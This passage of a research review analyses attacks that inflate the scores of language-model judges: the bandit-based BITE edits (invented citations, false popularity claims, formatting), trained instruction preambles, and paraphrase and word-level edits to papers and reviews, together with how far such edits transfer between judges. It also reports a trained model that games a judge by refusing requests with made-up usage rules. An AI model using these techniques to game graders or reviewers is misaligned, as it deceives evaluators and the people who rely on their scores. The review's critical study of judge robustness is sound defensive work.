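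Some loss from mismatch is unavoidable. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) reviews earlier results in which ε is the largest mismatch in any context. One result shows that a loss proportional to εT cannot be ruled out, and another gives an upper bound of Õ(d√T + ε√d·T) for a single linear model. BITE's eight models have 3,072 weights in total, so a bound of that form would multiply the mismatch by about 55, the square root of 3,072, while BITE's bound multiplies it by 3,072. The comparison is rough because BITE's mismatch term, ζ, is an average and can be much smaller than ε.

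Yang and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the attacker knows ζ in advance, because α depends on it. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) cites a result by Foster and colleagues that does not require knowing ζ. Yang and colleagues reply that the algorithm behind that result is impractical and may not extend to a separate model for each edit.

The theorem also requires a very large α. Suppose the linear model fits the judge perfectly, the noise in the judge's scores has a scale of about one point, and the theorem's guarantee is allowed a 5% chance of failing. The required α is then at least 100. With α at 100, an untried edit would have a priority of 100, while one that had just gained the maximum of eight points would have a priority of about 75. Over 25 rounds, BITE would therefore cycle through the eight edits about three times, almost regardless of the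 scores.

Regret is also an odd measure for this attack because it adds up the losses from every round, while the attacker cares only about the best answer. If one rewrite gains two points and the other 24 each lose one, the total reward is −22, but the attacker still gains two points by using the best rewrite.

Algorithms often do far better than their worst-case bounds, so the method may still work even though its guarantee is empty. But only experiments can show whether using a bandit helps, and the most important one compares BITE with a version that picks edits at random.

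### Does the context make a difference?

Yang and colleagues describe BITE as learning a policy for each judge, but the algorithm they give starts from scratch on each question. It takes one question and one answer as input, and it sets every A_b to I and every v_b to zero before the first round. If the experiments followed this procedure, nothing BITE learned about a judge on one question carried over to the next.

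We can infer from Yang and colleagues' algorithm that the context hardly varies within one question, though they do not discuss this. The question stays the same, and the edits are supposed to preserve the answer's meaning, which is what the embedding represents. When Yang and colleagues used the same embedding model to compare original answers with BITE's final versions, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.916 on AlpacaEval and 0.906 on Arena-Hard-Auto.

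A difference of that size barely affects the choice of edit. In the worked example, an edit with a reward of +1 had a priority of 1.207 when the context was unchanged. If the new context has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the old one, that priority rises to 1.221, and the priority of an edit with a reward of 0 rises from 0.707 to 0.771. BITE would still repeat the successful edit and drop the other one.

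With long answers, x may vary even less, because the embedding model by default cuts off text after 256 word pieces, or roughly 200 English words. An invented citation at the end of a longer answer would then not change x at all.

So BITE probably behaves almost like an ordinary bandit, which keeps an average reward for each edit and ignores the context. Li and colleagues call a bandit "context-free" when the options and the context are the same in every round. Their context-free baseline adds α/√n to an option's average reward after n trials, which is nearly the same rule as in the worked example. If this is right, the 384 numbers in x contribute little to the choice of edits, and a much simpler program should find edits about as well. Yang and colleagues did not test such a program. Their comparison methods either choose edits at random or always apply the same general rewrite.

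Context was useful at Yahoo because each visitor was different. Li and colleagues evaluated their algorithms on about 36 million events and reduced more than 1,000 facts about each visitor to six numbers. With all the data, LinUCB earned about 13% more clicks than the context-free baseline. With only 1% of the data, the advantage shrank to 2%. Even that was far more data than BITE gets in 25 rounds, and BITE's context has 64 times as many numbers.

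A version of LinUCB that shared some weights between articles did better with scarce data. It got 9% more clicks than the baseline when it learned from 1% of the events, because it also used a click on one article to update its estimates for others. BITE uses the version with separate weights.

An attacker could make more use of the context by keeping A_b and v_b from one question to the next. On the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard-Auto, BITE would then learn from 12,500 rounds. Each edit would average more than 1,500 trials by the end, compared with about three when the records are reset for each question. Because the contexts would differ as much as the questions do, BITE might learn, for example, that a judge rewards markdown in mathematics but not in creative writing, as Soumik found with Claude. It could also start each new question with edits that had worked on similar ones. The peer-review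 scenario, in which an author returns to the same judge many times, seems to assume something like this.

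## How far do scores rise, and how much of the rise is due to style?

BITE raised the scores of all five judges, even though its regret bound guarantees nothing over 25 rounds. Yang and colleagues compared it with eight other black-box attacks. Five are prompt injections or similar tricks, including the null model, and three are jailbreaks, which researchers built to get forbidden replies from chatbots. The table gives the average score lift for each judge.

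| Judge | BITE | Best of the other eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 2.01 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 1.91 | 1.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.73 | 1.49 |
| o3-mini | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.35 | 1.23 |

BITE came first with every judge, but with DeepSeek-R1 it beat the jailbreak method PAIR by only 0.05 points. The comparison with the prompt injections is uneven, because each injection got one attempt while BITE could keep the best of 25 attempts. The jailbreaks also got 25 attempts.

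These averages probably mix pointwise scores with pairwise verdicts, which use different scales. In a separate test with Qwen as the judge, the gain was 2.69 in pointwise grading and 1.42 in pairwise comparison, and the mean of the two is close to the 2.01 in the table. If the averages do mix the two, the paper's summary of "1–2 points on a 9-point scale" understates the pointwise effect. Pointwise scores rose from 6.35 to 8.55 on AlpacaEval and from 6.09 to 8.50 on Arena-Hard-Auto, close to the maximum of 9. In pairwise comparison on AlpacaEval, the average verdict against GPT-4o's answers rose from −0.83 to +0.27. If there were no ties, those averages would correspond to win rates of about 9% before the attack and 63% after it.

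On objective questions, which have a factual answer, BITE's attack success rate in pointwise grading was 96.0% on AlpacaEval and 95.8% on Arena-Hard-Auto. In pairwise comparison, it was 69.5% and 76.9%. Rates were similar on subjective questions, including 65.0% and 79.4% in pairwise comparison. In pointwise grading, scores rose more on objective questions than on subjective ones (3.82 points against 2.27 on Arena-Hard-Auto). Yang and colleagues see this as proof that style can distort judgments of correctness. But the answers to objective questions may also have had more room to rise because they started with lower scores.

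Yang and colleagues also tested BITE against JudgeDeceiver, a method from *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). JudgeDeceiver uses the judge's gradients to find a string that makes the judge favour a response, so the attacker needs the model's weights.

| Judge | JudgeDeceiver, 600 steps | BITE, 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.00 | 1.91 |
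| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Yang and colleagues write that BITE beats JudgeDeceiver even when JudgeDeceiver uses its full budget, but in their figures JudgeDeceiver is slightly ahead on Qwen3 8B. They say JudgeDeceiver scored zero on DeepSeek-R1-Distill because it optimises the first words of the judge's reply, and this judge writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. On these small judges, then, an attacker without access to the weights was at little or no disadvantage.

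### Which part of BITE does the work?

Yang and colleagues ran three simpler versions of the attack. In the first, a model rewrites the answer once to make it clearer and more helpful, without adding claims. The second repeats this rewrite for 25 rounds with BITE's pool of three answers. The third applies BITE's eight edits but picks them at random. Subtracting each version's lift from the next gives a rough value for each component:

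| Setting | One rewrite | 25 rounds of rewriting | Eight edits instead of rewriting | Bandit instead of random choice | BITE's total lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, pointwise, objective | 1.38 | +0.48 | +0.87 | +0.12 | 2.85 |
| AlpacaEval, pointwise, subjective | 0.90 | +0.19 | +0.72 | +0.04 | 1.85 |
| AlpacaEval, pairwise, objective | 0.44 | +0.19 | +0.39 | +0.09 | 1.11 |
| AlpacaEval, pairwise, subjective | 0.35 | +0.21 | +0.41 | +0.09 | 1.06 |
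| Arena-Hard, pointwise, objective | 2.17 | +0.85 | +0.68 | +0.12 | 3.82 |
| Arena-Hard, pointwise, subjective | 1.25 | +0.41 | +0.52 | +0.09 | 2.27 |
| Arena-Hard, pairwise, objective | 0.90 | +0.43 | −0.03 | +0.19 | 1.49 |
| Arena-Hard, pairwise, subjective | 0.69 | +0.34 | +0.43 | +0.15 | 1.61 |

The bandit adds very little. Choosing edits at random achieves 87% to 98% of BITE's lift. On objective AlpacaEval questions in pointwise grading, it succeeds on 94.8% of answers, compared with 96.0% for BITE. The bandit's contribution is probably real, since it is positive in every row. But the bandit gets only about three trials per edit, which leaves little time to learn, and the attacker keeps the best answer no matter how the search found it.

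BITE's final answers scored only 0.105 points higher on average than those from random choice, although they won or tied 90.9% of the head-to-head comparisons. If every pair that did not tie differed by exactly one point, BITE would have won about 20% of the comparisons, tied 71% and lost 9%. Random choice would then have won or tied about 80%.

The set of edits mattered more than the bandit in seven of the eight rows. The exception was pairwise comparison on objective Arena-Hard questions, where random edits succeeded on 69.3% of answers and repeated rewriting on 69.6%. The model that applied the edits made little difference. When Yang and colleagues replaced Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B with GPT-4.1-nano, the lift with Qwen as the judge rose by 0.18 points in pointwise grading and 0.06 in pairwise comparison.

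### Papers or reviews?

The peer-review case study produced the same ranking of methods, but the size of the effect varied much more between judges:

| Judge | Starting score | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 |
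| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 |

Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 raised their scores by about two points, and the other three judges raised theirs by less than half a point. Llama and o3-mini started with high scores, which had less room to rise. A high starting score does not explain why Qwen's increase was only 0.49 points here, when it showed the largest increase on chatbot answers.

It is unclear whether BITE edited papers or reviews in this experiment. In the main text, Yang and colleagues warn that authors could inflate the scores of their own submissions, which implies that BITE edited papers. In the appendix, they say that they generated reviews of AI-written papers and then had BITE restyle the reviews. Chen and colleagues designed the benchmark's judge to score papers and other research outputs, so the account in the main text fits the benchmark better. If BITE edited papers, the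 result describes a way to get a paper accepted, but if it edited reviews, the result shows only that the judge gave restyled reviews higher scores.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had a language model rewrite 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They gave the new versions to AI reviewers built on GPT-5.1 and a Claude model. Scores rose by 0.45 points on average, even though each paper was rewritten only once, with no search for a higher-scoring version. However, the rewriting model had also received an AI review of each paper, so some of the rise may have come from answering specific objections rather than from changes in style.

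*Judging a Review by its Cover* compared 674 human-written reviews with 4,044 rewrites that kept the reviewers' judgments and recommendations. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 23 of 29 measures of review quality changed significantly, with 18 rising and five falling. All five that fell came from ScholarPeer, which compares each review with a human-written one. Polishing a text can therefore lower its score, depending on how the judge assesses it.

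### Did the edits preserve the meaning?

Three of BITE's eight edits add new content to the answer: the invented citation, the claim about earlier evaluators and the irrelevant fact. GPT-5's ratings of how equivalent the edited answers are to the originals only partly reflect this. The citation scored lowest, at 0.717, but the irrelevant fact scored 0.950, higher than the cheerful tone (0.887), which adds no new content.

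These ratings apply to single edits, while a final answer may contain several. Yang and colleagues also do not report which edits the winning answers contained, so it is unknown how much of the rise came from false citations. When they regressed score changes on features of the text, length and italics were associated with higher scores for all five judges. But the citation edit puts the invented book title in italics, so the association with italics may be partly due to the citations.

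The other check on meaning was the embedding similarity between the original and final answers, which averaged just above 0.9 on both chat benchmarks. Such high values suggest that the final answers stayed on topic and kept much of the original wording, but they cannot show that the claims are the same. Feuer and colleagues' change from "always holds" to "never holds" reverses a claim, yet it would probably barely alter the embedding of a long answer. The embedding can also leave out text added at the end, because the embedding model has a length limit.

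A lower similarity score would not prove that the meaning had changed, either. On Arena-Hard-Auto, answers repeatedly rewritten for clarity had a similarity of 0.797, well below BITE's, even though the instructions ruled out new claims. Yang and colleagues don't report the similarity between answers that contradict each other, so it is hard to know how reassuring a figure above 0.9 should be.

People can check more directly whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. For *Judging a Review by its Cover*, three graduate students compared 50 reviews with their rewritten versions, and two students rated each pair. In 94% of the ratings, the student said both versions would give the paper's author essentially the same feedback. Yang and colleagues report no such human check.

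### The best of 26 noisy scores

Even an unchanged answer would appear to improve under BITE's procedure, because the attacker collects 26 scores, including the first, and reports the highest. If the judge's scores for one answer follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the highest of 25 is about 1.97σ above the average.

With σ = 0.5, an unchanged answer would therefore seem to gain about one point. If we ignore score rounding and the maximum of 9, roughly half of such answers would pass the one-point threshold for a successful attack. With σ = 0.25, the apparent gain would be half a point, and only a few percent would pass.

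In a real search, some edited answers do deserve higher scores from the judge's point of view, so the winner's lead is only partly luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this split for systems that try several changes and keep the best-scoring one. With independent noise, the winner's score overstates its true value on average by:

κ_K · e² / √(s² + e²)

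Here e and s are the standard deviations of the noise and of the candidates' true scores. The number κ_K is the average value of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four draws, 1.77 for 16 and about 1.97 for 25. If e and s are both 0.5, the winner among 25 candidates scores about 1.4 points above the average candidate, and half of that lead is due to noise. The formula fits BITE only loosely, because BITE builds each answer on an earlier one.

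Hu and Tang also measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored best. When the models used 16 test items to choose between versions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on new items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

Yang and colleagues do not report scoring the same answer twice, so σ is unknown for BITE's judges. Some other judges are inconsistent. In *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), Qwen3-32B judged the same MT-Bench comparisons three times and gave the same verdict every time in only 61.3% of cases.

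How much a judge's verdicts and scores vary when it repeats a judgment depends heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict 13.3% of the time at temperature 1 and 2.8% at temperature 0, while GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports that raising the temperature increased the average standard deviation of repeated scores from 0.07 to 0.59 and then 1.01, though its scores may not be on the same scale as BITE's. Even at temperature 0, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that verdict variance ranged from 0.13% for a Claude Haiku judge to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reached about 40% on close calls.

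*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports more favourable results. Nine of its 12 essay-grading judges reached a reliability of at least 0.80 from a single grading. But reliability measures a judge's noise relative to the differences between essays, so it can be high even when the noise is large, if the essays differ enough. Scores for the starting answers on AlpacaEval had a standard deviation of 2.72. If 90% of that variance came from real differences between answers, the standard deviation of the judge's noise, σ, would still be about 0.86, enough for an unchanged answer to gain about 1.7 points.

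Comparing BITE with its simpler versions puts a rough limit on the effect of luck. Random choice and repeated rewriting also keep the best of 26 scores, so luck should raise their results about as much as BITE's and mostly cancel out in the comparison. A single rewrite gets only one new score, so luck does not raise its average. The headline lifts still include the effect of luck because they compare BITE's best score with the original score, and so does the comparison with one-shot prompt injections.

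The extra lift from repeating the rewrite should include most of the selection effect, along with any real differences between rewrites. In pointwise grading, it was 0.19 to 0.85 points, or 10% to 22% of BITE's total lift, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the result. This could underestimate the selection effect if later rewrites made the answers worse, because fewer of the 25 scores would have had a chance of being the highest.

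Luck also affects pairwise comparisons. On AlpacaEval, it could mostly only help the attacker, because the starting answers nearly always lost. Suppose the judge has a 10% chance of reversing each losing verdict. A clear win requires reversals in both presentation orders, which happens in 1% of rounds. Over 25 rounds, about 22% of unchanged answers would get at least one clear win. BITE's success rates of 65.0% and 69.5% are far higher, though a noisier judge would narrow the gap.

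### Did some answers deserve a higher score?

In pointwise grading, a single rewrite for clarity succeeded on 64.1% of answers to objective AlpacaEval questions and 70.2% on Arena-Hard-Auto. This is the hardest result to call an error, because most people would also give a clearer explanation a better grade. The judge's prompt, as Yang and colleagues print it, refers to evaluation criteria and a scoring rubric but lists neither, so the judge had no instruction to ignore clarity.

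On objective AlpacaEval questions, this rewrite earned almost half as many points as BITE. But BITE's points may have a different explanation, because most of its edits are not meant to make an answer clearer. Although Markdown can help a reader find the main point, emojis, redundant sentences and irrelevant facts usually don't. Yet in seven of the eight settings, random edits from BITE's list beat 25 rounds of rewriting for clarity by 0.39 to 0.87 points. Luck should affect both methods about equally, so this gap is the paper's best evidence that judges reward something other than quality, though it includes the effect of false citations and claims of popularity as well as style.

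Even without an attack, a higher score is a weak sign of a better answer to the same question. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used a judge's scores to choose the best of four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. This achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice, partly because the judge gave equal scores in 67% of the comparisons between answers. In a test with two answers per prompt, having the judge compare the answers directly raised the share of the improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. This is a reason to give more weight to BITE's pairwise success rates, which are 65% to 79%, than to its pointwise ones, which are above 94%.

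The effect of style is easier to isolate in mathematics, because persuasive wording cannot make a wrong solution right. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), persuasive language raised judges' scores for incorrect solutions by up to 8% on average across six mathematics benchmarks, and larger judges were not much more resistant. BITE raised the average pointwise score on AlpacaEval by about a third, but the two studies' judges, tasks and edits were too different for a direct comparison. Yang and colleagues could have run a similar test with their objective questions, but they do not report results separately for correct and incorrect answers.

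## What other ways of searching for such edits have been tried?

The simplest attack makes the same edit to every answer without using any scores. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan et al., 2025) tested five such edits on MT-Bench answers by Command R7B, a small Cohere model. Judges scored each answer separately, from 1 to 10.

Three of the edits resemble items on BITE's list: redundant sentences, an invented book citation and a claim that most people rated the answer highly. The fourth appends a fixed four-word phrase that other researchers found by searching against a judge on different data. The fifth shows the judge the original answer followed by a polished version, so it may improve the content as well as the style. The table gives the change in average score.

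| Edit | Command R+ | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant sentences | +0.02 | −0.22 | −0.79 | −0.28 |
| Claimed popularity | +0.03 | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.23 |
| Invented citation | +0.11 | −0.10 | −0.48 | −0.10 |
| Four-word phrase | +0.12 | −0.25 | −0.34 | −0.08 |
| Polished version added | +0.32 | +0.13 | −0.01 | +0.16 |

Edits that exploit a known bias do not reliably raise a judge's scores. Lengthening the answers raised the average score from 7.29 to 7.31 with Command R+, the judge that Alazraki and colleagues normally use, but lowered it from 6.40 to 5.61 with GPT-4o-mini. Every edit except polishing lowered the average with the three other judges.

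Lengthening had almost no effect on average for Command R+, but it had larger effects on particular kinds of question. It raised the score for coding from 6.33 to 6.99 and for mathematics from 3.43 to 3.88. It lowered the scores for reasoning and for extraction, which involves pulling specific facts out of a text. An attacker who lengthened only the kinds of answer that gained would have raised the average by about 0.14 points. Even that small estimate is optimistic, because it depends on choosing the question types after seeing the results.

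These results also help explain why BITE works. Choosing edits at random from BITE's list achieved most of BITE's lift, yet similar edits do almost nothing when an attacker applies each one once. This is probably because the random version tries 25 rewrites and keeps the best, so it can discard any that lower the score. The comparison is loose because the judges and answers were different.

### Training a model to write instructions

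The main attack by Alazraki and colleagues changes the instructions that produce an answer rather than editing the finished answer. A small model, the preamble generator, reads a question and writes a "preamble", a set of instructions that the answering model receives along with the question. A judge scores the answer without seeing the preamble, and reinforcement learning trains the generator to write preambles that lead to high scores. The answering model's weights do not change.

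The generator, written π, is trained to maximise the average score:

J(π) = E[R(q, c)]

Here q is a question from the training set, and c is the answer that the frozen model gives after reading q and a preamble p from the generator. R is the judge's score. To learn from it, the generator writes two preambles for the same question, p and p′, which lead to the answers c and c′. The training then reduces this loss:

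L = ( R(q, c) − R(q, c′) − β[ ln(π(p)/π_ref(p)) − ln(π(p′)/π_ref(p′)) ] )²

π(p) is the probability that the generator writes p, and π_ref(p) is the same probability before training. The loss compares the gap between the two scores with the square bracket, which measures how far training has shifted the generator towards p and away from p′. It is zero when the shift is in proportion to the gap.

Suppose c scores 8 and c′ scores 6. Before training the bracket is 0, so the loss is 2² = 4. The generator can reduce it by making p more likely and p′ less likely. If both answers had scored 7, the loss would already be zero.

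The constant β sets the size of the shift. Alazraki and colleagues use 0.03, so a gap of one point requires a bracket of about 33, which would multiply the odds of p against p′ by roughly 300 trillion. A preamble can have up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and at that length, making each token of p only about 7% more likely would be enough.

With such a low β, the preambles are only weakly constrained to resemble ordinary English. Those for Command models mostly read like advice on taking an exam. A generator built on Llama 3.1 8B kept repeating the same phrases, and when it had no instruction to follow, it produced meaningless strings of letters. These repetitive and meaningless preambles also raised the scores.

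Training the generator took at most 128,000 judge queries, which cost about $500. BITE would use as many queries on about 4,900 answers in pointwise grading. After training, however, the attacker needs no more queries. The generator writes one preamble for each new question, and nobody picks the best of many scores, so the results mostly avoid the luck that inflates BITE's score gains.

The gains were smaller than BITE's. With Command R+ as the judge, the average score rose by 0.64 points for Command R7B (from 7.29 to 7.93), by 0.35 for the larger Command R, and by 0.16 for Llama 3.1 70B. All three 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, though Llama's does so only narrowly (0.02 to 0.59).

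Most of the effect does not depend on the question. When Alazraki and colleagues trained a generator that could not see the question, Command R7B still gained 0.47 points. The gains of the two larger models shrank by at most 0.04 points.

### Did the answers get better?

About 60% of Command R7B's gain came from mathematics, where its score rose from 3.43 to 6.51. Its scores for writing, science and the humanities were already above 8.6 and barely changed. The rise in mathematics would be justified if the model had started getting the problems right.

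The preambles probably had not improved the answers themselves. Alazraki and colleagues compared the final answers to the mathematics and reasoning questions with the known solutions. Across the three models, 45.9% were correct without the preambles and 44.2% with them. The judge also had reference solutions, which makes the higher scores harder to justify. But the layout had changed, and the new answers set out their reasoning in separate paragraphs under explanatory headings. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that this alone may account for the higher scores, which fits Soumik's finding that some judges always chose markdown on mathematics questions.

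The accuracy check averages over three models, so it could hide an improvement in one of them, and the jump in mathematics came mainly from Command R7B. MT-Bench also has only 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. The check looks only at final answers, so it gives no credit for sound working that ends in a small mistake, though a teacher might.

A second check largely fills both gaps. Experts rated Command R7B's answers in all subjects from 1 to 10, without knowing which ones came from the attack. The ordinary answers averaged 6.22 and the attack's answers 6.24, a difference of 0.02, while the judge's score rose by 0.64.

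This comparison is not very precise. With 240 ratings behind each average, and assuming individual ratings had a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin of error on the difference would be about half a point, so people may have liked the new answers slightly more. These ratings are still better evidence of a fault in the judge than anything in the BITE experiments, because Yang and colleagues did not ask people whether the winning answers were better.

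The method does not preserve the meaning of any particular answer, though, because the frozen model writes a new answer from scratch and may make different claims. The two checks show only that quality stayed about the same on average.

Training can change much more than style when the meaning doesn't have to stay the same. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the answering model itself, Llama 3.1 8B, on a judge's scores in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The model learned to refuse requests by citing made-up usage rules, and it won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

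### Paraphrasing an abstract until the score rises

*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) sets explicit limits on how far the text may change. The attack rewrites only the abstract of a scientific paper, and the judge is a language model that reviews the whole paper. A second model is given its earlier paraphrases with their review scores and generates a new one aimed at a higher score, without using a list of edits.

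Each step of the search works as follows:

1. The attacking model writes eight paraphrases of the abstract.
2. The program discards any paraphrase that strays too far from the original. Its BERTScore, a measure of similarity based on a language model's representation of each word, must be at least 0.85. Its perplexity must be no more than 1.2 times the original's, which keeps the wording natural.
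3. The program puts each remaining paraphrase into the paper, and the reviewing model scores the new version eight times. The average counts as the paraphrase's score.
4. The attacking model receives the paraphrases and their scores as examples for the next step.

After 32 steps, the attacker keeps the highest-scoring paraphrase from any step. Kaneko counts 32 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 queries for one paper, about 80 times as many as BITE uses.

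Kaneko collected 128 rejected papers for each of five conferences, all of which the reviewing model had given less than half of the maximum score. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the reviewers. The attackers were the same three models and two open ones, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 30B. The table shows four of the conferences. It gives a range for the attack because success depended on which model attacked and whether that model saw the full paper.

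| Conference and scale | Original abstract | Plain paraphrasing | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (1–6) | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9–4.8 |
| ICML (1–5) | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0–3.7 |
| ICLR (0–10) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2–6.4 |
| AAAI (1–8) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.4–5.7 |

At ACL, the fifth conference, the attack raised scores from 2.1 to between 2.8 and 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. It is unclear whether showing the attacking model the full paper helps. Kaneko writes that it does, but the higher scores in the results are labeled as coming from the setting with only the abstract.

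These are large changes for a rewrite of one paragraph, and some of the rise is probably luck. Papers entered the study only if the reviewing model gave them low scores, so some would have scored higher on a second reading anyway. The search also keeps the best of up to 256 paraphrases. The highest of 256 random draws lies about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, while averaging eight scores divides the noise by about 2.8. So if the reported scores come from the search itself, even an unchanged abstract would appear to gain about one standard deviation of a single review score.

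Kaneko used plain paraphrasing as a rough control, generating the same number of paraphrases without showing the model any scores. The average score rose by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, and the search that used feedback gained 0.4 to 2.3 points more. If the control also kept its best paraphrase, it had the same chance of a lucky score, and the gap reflects the use of feedback. Otherwise, picking the best paraphrase explains part of the gap. The advantage also depended on the attacking model, and with Qwen3 30B it was not statistically significant at three of the five conferences.

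Three doctoral students rated how well the paraphrases kept the meaning of 64 abstracts, from 0 (completely different) to 2 (the same). The attack averaged about 1.7, as did plain paraphrasing. PAIR, the jailbreak method that nearly matched BITE with DeepSeek-R1, averaged about 0.6, so some of its success in that comparison may have come from changing what the answers said.

Even with an average of 1.7, some paraphrases may have changed the meaning in ways that matter. If no abstract got a 0, the students saw a partial change of meaning in roughly a quarter of their ratings. A search that rewards higher scores might well favour paraphrases that strengthen a claim, for example by dropping a "may". Kaneko does not report whether scores rose more for the abstracts whose meaning changed.

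It is also unknown whether people would have scored the papers higher with the new abstracts. Kaneko compared the model's scores with real ICLR reviews and found that the attack raised the model's scores to roughly one to two points above the human ones. But those reviewers had read the original abstracts. A fairer test would ask people to review both versions.

### Changing words, letters and punctuation

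Smaller edits also seem to work, according to Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Breaking the Reviewer*. They had a language model review a paper, then looked for wording that the review shared with the paper, assuming the model had paid most attention to those passages. They applied older attack programs to these passages. Two of the programs replace words with near-synonyms, two introduce typing errors or stray punctuation, and one rewrites sentences in the style of the Bible.

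The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1. On 523 papers submitted to ICLR between 2020 and 2023, the attacks succeeded in 71% to 92% of cases and used an average of 25 to 69 queries per paper.

The success rates are less impressive than they look. Each judge rated a paper from 1 to 10 on eight aspects, such as clarity and originality, and Lin and colleagues added up the ratings. An attack succeeded if the total rose by at least one point, so raising a single rating by one was enough. On average, the total rose by 2.4 to 4.7 points, or 0.3 to 0.6 per aspect.

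As with BITE, keeping the best of many noisy scores could produce much of this. If a second reading of an unchanged paper had a 10% chance of raising its total by at least one point, about 93% of papers would get such an increase within 25 readings. Lin and colleagues' significance test compares the version the search selected with a score for the original, so it cannot rule out that the version was selected because of a lucky score. Scoring the unchanged paper as many times as the attack scored edited versions would provide the missing control.

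The gains also vary more between judges than between edits, as one would expect if they depended largely on how much each judge's scores fluctuate. With GPT-4o, stray punctuation raised the total by 4.05 points, synonyms by about 4.7 and the biblical style by 4.73. With Llama, the five programs raised it by between 2.36 and 2.98 points. It is hard to think of a stylistic preference that both stray punctuation and biblical style would satisfy.

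A high similarity score also does not guarantee that a word-level edit preserves meaning. In an example from Lin and colleagues, one program changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which reverses the meaning. Yet the sentences this program altered had an average BERTScore of 0.98, far above the 0.85 minimum that Kaneko required for an abstract.

### Comparing the methods

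The table also shows each gain as a share of its scale's full range, because the scales differ too much for the raw gains to be compared easily. BITE's row uses its pointwise results, and the row for fixed edits covers all three answering models with Command R+ as the judge.

The shares do not rank the methods by strength. The papers in Kaneko's study started with low scores and had more room to rise than the answers in the reinforcement-learning study, which already averaged between 7.3 and 8.1 out of 10. BITE, the paraphrase search and the small text edits also keep the best of many noisy scores, which raises their results, while the fixed edits and the trained preambles do not. The judges in these five rows were all released in 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

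| Method | What changes | Feedback | Judge queries | Gain | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed edits | The finished answer | None | None | −0.17 to +0.32 | −2% to +4% |
| BITE | The finished answer, through eight kinds of edit | Change in score after each edit | 26 per answer | 2.2 to 2.4 | 28% to 30% |
| Trained preambles | The instructions to the answering model | Gap between the scores of two answers | Up to 128,000 in training, then none | 0.16 to 0.64 | 2% to 7% |
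| Paraphrase search | The abstract of a paper | Scores of earlier paraphrases | 2,048 per paper | 0.6 to 2.7 | 10% to 50% |
| Small text edits | Letters, words or sentences in a paper | Total of eight ratings | 25 to 69 per paper | 2.4 to 4.7 | 3% to 7% |

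## Do edits found on one judge work on another?

The gains from BITE and the paraphrase search were both measured on the judge that had guided the search. But an author may not know which model will review a paper, and a developer may want answers that score well on several benchmarks. In both cases, the edits have to work on a judge that the attacker never queried. The evidence on whether they do seems to conflict, since BITE's edits mostly failed on other judges while edits from the other two methods kept much of their effect.

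Yang and colleagues took the answers that had succeeded against one of their five judges and had the other four grade them. Their transfer rate is the share of these answers that also succeeded with the second judge. It was low for most pairs of judges and depended on the direction of transfer. Edits found on other judges rarely worked on Qwen3-235B, even though attacking it directly raised its scores more than those of any other judge. Edits found on Qwen3 worked comparatively well on the other judges. Transferred edits worked most often on DeepSeek-R1.

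Kaneko compared the final scores that paraphrased abstracts received from the model that guided the search and from a different model. The original papers averaged 2.7 across the five conferences.

| Reviewing model | Same model in search and test | Different models | Share of the gain that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 3.5 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 61% |

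In the first row, the gain falls from 1.5 points to 0.8, so 53% of it carries over. Not all of the remaining gain comes from the search, because paraphrasing without feedback also raised scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Paraphrasing could account for most of the 0.5 points left in the Gemini row, but it is less likely to explain the gains in the other two rows.

Alazraki and colleagues trained their preamble generator on scores from Command R+ and then had three other judges grade Command R7B's answers.

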